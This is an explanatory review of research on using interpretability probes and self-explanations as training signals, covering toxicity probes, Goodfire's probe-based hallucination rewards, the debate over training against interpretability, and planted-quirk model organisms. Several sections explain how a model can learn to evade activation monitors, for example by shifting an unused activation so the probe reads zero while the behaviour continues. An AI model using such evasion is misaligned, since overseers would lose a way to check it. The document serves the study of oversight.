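Researchers can also use explanations as a training signal, either by finetuning a model on reasons for its own answers or by reading its activations and rewarding or penalising what they find. The model's behaviour may then come to match the explanation, which is usually the aim. But the explanation may instead no longer reflect the behaviour, and the researchers then lose a way of checking the model.

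A small example shows both. Suppose two activations rise when a model answers an insult. The first, a, sets how rude the reply is. The second, b, normally equals a but has no effect on the reply. On polite messages both are zero, so a probe can detect rudeness from the score a + b. Researchers then finetune the model on rude text, which pulls a towards 1, while penalising the probe's score:

$$(a-1)^2 + \lambda\,(a+b)^2.$$

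If b must equal a, the loss at λ = 1 is lowest at a = 0.2, so the replies become 80% less rude. If b can move freely, the loss is lowest at a = 1 and b = −1. The replies are as rude as before, the probe reads zero, and a larger λ makes no difference. Starting from a = b = 1, training in small steps first cuts a to about 0.45 and then brings it back to 1, so a researcher who stopped early would think the penalty had worked. A new probe could still detect the rudeness by reading a alone.

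### Training a model to name the words that mattered

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built example explanations from language models' own behaviour to train the models to give faithful reasons for their answers. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, a finetuned version of Llama 2, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and sorting headlines by topic.

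For each text, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a blank marker and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They built the explanation around the word whose removal caused the largest fall, using one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the model learned to name "hate", to repeat the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or to rewrite it as "I love waking up early" to flip the answer. They trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples to keep it from losing other skills.

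An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit changed the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of the larger model's explanations that were faithful before and after training.

| Style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blank it out | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Rewrite to flip the answer | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

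Training on explanations raised scores in 15 of 18 cases across both model sizes. Training on the correct labels instead mostly left scores about the same or lowered them.

The scores are low partly because, in most tweets, no single word decides the answer. Tweets have only two possible labels, so if any one word can flip the answer, the most influential word does. For the larger model, one word could flip the answer in 30% of a sample of training tweets. A score of 25.5% is therefore close to the highest possible from naming one word, provided the finetuned model's answers are about as easy to flip as the original's.

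The model's answers may be easier to flip after training. On headlines, the larger model's accuracy fell from 82% to 60% after it learned to name words, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy. A model with less stable answers may change them whichever word is blanked out, which would raise the score without improving the explanations. Blanking out random words before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this. This is less of a concern for tweets, where accuracy rose.

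The gains carried over best in the naming style. When the larger model could name any number of words in a tweet, its score still rose from 23% to 44%, and the trained models stayed ahead when the researchers compared explanations of equal length. The other two styles showed no such consistent advantage. Learning to name words in tweets also helped with blanking and rewriting them, and it improved naming by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on headlines. The other styles mostly failed to carry over to new tasks.

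Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers excluded badly formatted answers before and after training, and a model that had only learned to produce single words would do no better when asked to rewrite a sentence. They also checked whether the model had a fixed habit of naming certain words. It often named "not", "hate" and "love" in tweets but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" in headlines, which they take as a hint of a general ability to explain itself.

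But anyone can guess that "Iraq" decides the topic of a headline. The model may have learned which words usually matter to classifiers without learning anything about its own computation. Training a model on explanations computed from a different model would test this. If its score rose just as much, the training would have taught it about texts rather than about itself. Li and colleagues made a related comparison with their questions about removed hints, and a copy of the target model predicted the target's behavior much better than another model did. So some of the gain here may be specific to the model, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

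### Training against toxicity probes

A probe reads a model's activations directly instead of relying on the reasons the model states in text. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B against probes for toxic replies. They chose a version without safety training, because the usual version is rarely toxic, and asked it to respond to toxic online comments. They labelled its replies with a text classifier and trained each probe on 500 examples to predict the label from the average activation at one layer.

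They tried two kinds of training. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model to make the least toxic one more likely relative to the most toxic one. For comparison, they repeated this with the text classifier in place of the probe. In supervised training, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments, but also included the probe's estimate of toxicity in the loss. Backpropagation ran through the probe, as in the example with a and b.

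The table shows the results, with AUC in the probe columns. Held-out probes had no influence on the model's training, and retrained probes were trained on the finished model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
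| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with probes cut toxic replies from 23% to about 15%, and the probes still worked afterwards. Detection fell most in the run where a text classifier chose the pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that pairs chosen by a probe encourage the model to keep the features that the probe reads. That might explain the difference between the runs, but a simpler reason why the model didn't evade its probe is that the probe scored replies only before training began. The loss then compared only texts, so changing the activations without changing the text would not have lowered it.

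Supervised training allowed some evasion. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, while a newly trained one detected toxicity as well as before, as in the a and b example but on a small scale. The penalty also did little to reduce toxicity. Imitating toxic comments raised toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty only reduced this to 35%. When the researchers tried penalty strengths from 1 to 1,000 with ten probes, the rate stayed between 32% and 42% with no consistent decline, which could be due to a free b or to noise.

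The results are noisy because the researchers ran each kind of training once and measured each toxicity rate on 100 comments, so the difference between 35% and 38% is three replies. AUC measures only whether toxic replies get higher scores than harmless ones. The researchers think supervised training lowered the scores of both. If so, a monitor with a fixed cut-off would miss more toxic replies until somebody reset it. Toxicity is easy to see in a reply, so the experiment provides little evidence about deception, where a probe would be most useful. Other studies have found that whether models learn to evade monitors of their activations depends heavily on the training method and the kind of probe.

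### A probe as the reward for correcting false claims

Goodfire used probes to tackle hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as facts. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning in four steps:

1. The model writes a long answer. One probe marks the factual claims in it, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
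2. When that estimate is high, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text.
4. Training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. A language model also scores them for clarity and relevance, so that the trained model can't succeed by writing nonsense.

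The probes learned from examples labelled by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Using Gemini itself as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes.

The frozen copy prevents the workaround in the a and b example. The copy receives only text, so its b stays the same even if the model in training changes its own b. The model could still learn to write text that fools the copy. To check for this, the researchers had Gemini grade the final answers, and it found 58% fewer false claims. Gemini also labelled the probes' training examples, so the probes and the final test may share its mistakes, although the researchers checked many of the grades by hand.

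Of the 58%, only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 13 came from interventions that fixed or retracted individual claims, and 35 came from inserting the interventions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. An untrained model with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved roughly half of the total. The 58% is therefore the combined effect of the model and the probes, and training on a reading of the model's internals accounts for a much smaller part. The 10 points do seem genuine, since the trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6).

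The reward probes also still worked after the training. Using them to choose the best of 32 interventions gave almost the same results whether the probes read the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. Training had changed what the model wrote without much changing how it represented a given text. The probes for false claims still worked too, catching 56% of false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were in fact false. This is less surprising, because the training never optimized directly against them.

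In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said that the model became somewhat nonsensical if trained for too long, so the team stopped. By then, they had not seen it get around the probes. McGrath argued that the model could get around them without Gemini noticing only if it could predict what a more capable model with web search would find, which is implausible. This is a good argument for factual claims, but it depends on an independent way to check the answer. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for general readers, calls the result only a first data point.

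In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe that predicted almost perfectly whether a small model's solution to an arithmetic puzzle was correct. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. So a probe that is accurate before training may not make a good reward.

### Choosing what a model learns from each text

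Goodfire regards the hallucination work as an early step in a larger programme. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, proposes using interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each training example. For instance, training a model on many texts that solve maths problems in the voice of a pirate makes it better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate, and the designer may want only the improvement in maths.

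The company breaks the effect of the text down with a sparse autoencoder. Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature j, $z_{t,j}$ its activity at token t, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation there. Over T tokens, the text's effect on the feature is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_{t,j}\; d_j^\top g_t .$$

This gives a list of labelled features that the text would strengthen or weaken, including ones nobody asked for, such as a habit of starting sentences with "So". A person, or a language model following written principles, could then choose which changes to keep.

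Goodfire says that removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't stop a model from learning to talk like a pirate, because the training text still rewards it and the model learns another way to represent it. The company's rule is "not fighting backprop", which means changing what training rewards instead of blocking what the model is learning. Goodfire says it has algorithms that do this, but it has published too few details for outsiders to judge yet whether they work. McGrath gives both commercial and safety reasons for the secrecy.

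The approach also relies on the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and the tests with different seeds and random networks gave reason to doubt those labels. A designer who deletes the "pirate" feature's share of an update may also delete something else, or miss part of what makes the model talk like a pirate. People would notice either mistake in the model's answers when the target is a pirate accent, but they might not when it is a motive the model rarely acts on.

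### Keeping some tools out of training

Critics object to any training on interpretability tools. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic warning in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). Training that penalises the bad thoughts a detector finds favours both good thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz later named such training "the most forbidden technique".

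In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion from February 2026, critics apply the warning to Goodfire's plan. One points out that splitting an update into labelled parts would be safe only if people understood all the parts. Since they don't, whatever the training still rewards will move into the parts they don't understand. Another participant defends the general idea by pointing to human compassion. People feel rewarded just from believing that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain reads beliefs and turns them into rewards. Yet most people stay compassionate as they age. The example shows that such a system can be stable, but it doesn't explain how to build one.

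Goodfire replies, in part, that the outcome depends on the method. The company agrees that sending gradients through a probe teaches a model to fool it, but offers the frozen copy as evidence that other methods can avoid this. That evidence covers one behaviour, one model and 360 training steps. In the a and b example, rudeness falls before it returns, so a short run can't rule out evasion in a longer one. But the critics' claim that training always ruins the tool eventually also goes beyond the evidence. In the example, the probe fails only because b can change and the training text keeps rewarding rudeness. If nothing rewards the bad behaviour, dropping it may be easier than hiding it from the probe.

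Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute, so they could be sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Tools that need more compute, such as explainers that answer questions about activations, could be kept for auditing the finished model. This follows the same logic as judging a selector with an evaluator that was never trained alongside it.

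A separate tool may still fail if it relies on the same signal as the one used in training. In the example, a second probe that learned to read a + b would fail along with the first. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, and it describes all such safeguards as hypothetical until tested. An audit can also become part of training by accident. If developers retrain a model until it passes, they are selecting for models that pass, though far more weakly than if they applied a penalty at every training step.

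The two sides are closer on present practice than their argument suggests. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't currently recommend these methods for making a model less deceptive. McGrath said that they shouldn't yet be used to train the most advanced models, and would first want tests with hidden problems to show that auditors can still find them at least as well as before. Until then, there is a strong case for keeping at least one good tool out of training, because people can add it to training later but may not be able to make it reliable again once the model has learned to satisfy it.

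### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to read

Tests of that kind need models with known problems. Researchers usually create these "model organisms" by finetuning an ordinary model to have a quirk, then check whether a tool can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the result depends on how researchers add the quirk.

The researchers trained 61 versions of two models with about a billion weights each. One group treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian food, and the last brought up submarines in any military discussion. The researchers used seven training methods for each quirk. Six involved extra finetuning on conversations, invented documents or preferences, with or without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh added the quirk to the preference data from the model's original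 training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

A stronger quirk is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until almost all versions in a group showed the quirk about equally often when a prompt called for it. They then applied the logit lens (one of the tools in Pando) and three other tools, mostly to text unrelated to the quirk:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
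- Activation steering exaggerates the difference between the quirky model and its original, so that the quirk shows up in the text.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

How easy a quirk was to find varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk, tool or base model to another. Most consistently, quirks from the more realistic seventh method were among the hardest to find with activation oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated text, which earlier researchers had found to hide quirks, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The results also changed when the researchers generated the training data differently. They hardly changed when the data was reshuffled, at least for the baking quirk, so random variation in training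 doesn't explain the differences.

The quirks became much harder to find when the researchers passed them on by training a fresh model of the other type on conversations written by a quirky model. When the behaviour was equally strong, activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these student models, compared with 41% in directly trained models. The rate was under 6% for students whose teacher had learned from preferences. The researchers suspect that ordinary finetuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, and that a student learning from another model's normal writing doesn't acquire these traces.

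All these results come from comparing a quirky model with its original. Without the original, the oracles and the logit lens generally did worse, and auditors of a commercial model often have no clean version to compare it with. The study is also limited because its models are small, its quirks are harmless, and two models that show a behaviour at equal rates may still differ in other ways. Still, it gives reason to doubt success rates from any single planted quirk, including the one in Anthropic's auditing benchmark for natural language autoencoders.

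Evasion is also hard to diagnose. If a probe works less well after training, the model may have learned to evade it, or training may have changed the model's representations for unrelated reasons. Wehner and Fritz saw the largest drop in detection in a training run that involved no probe. To show that training on a tool made it less effective, researchers need a comparison model that behaves the same way but learned to do so without the tool.
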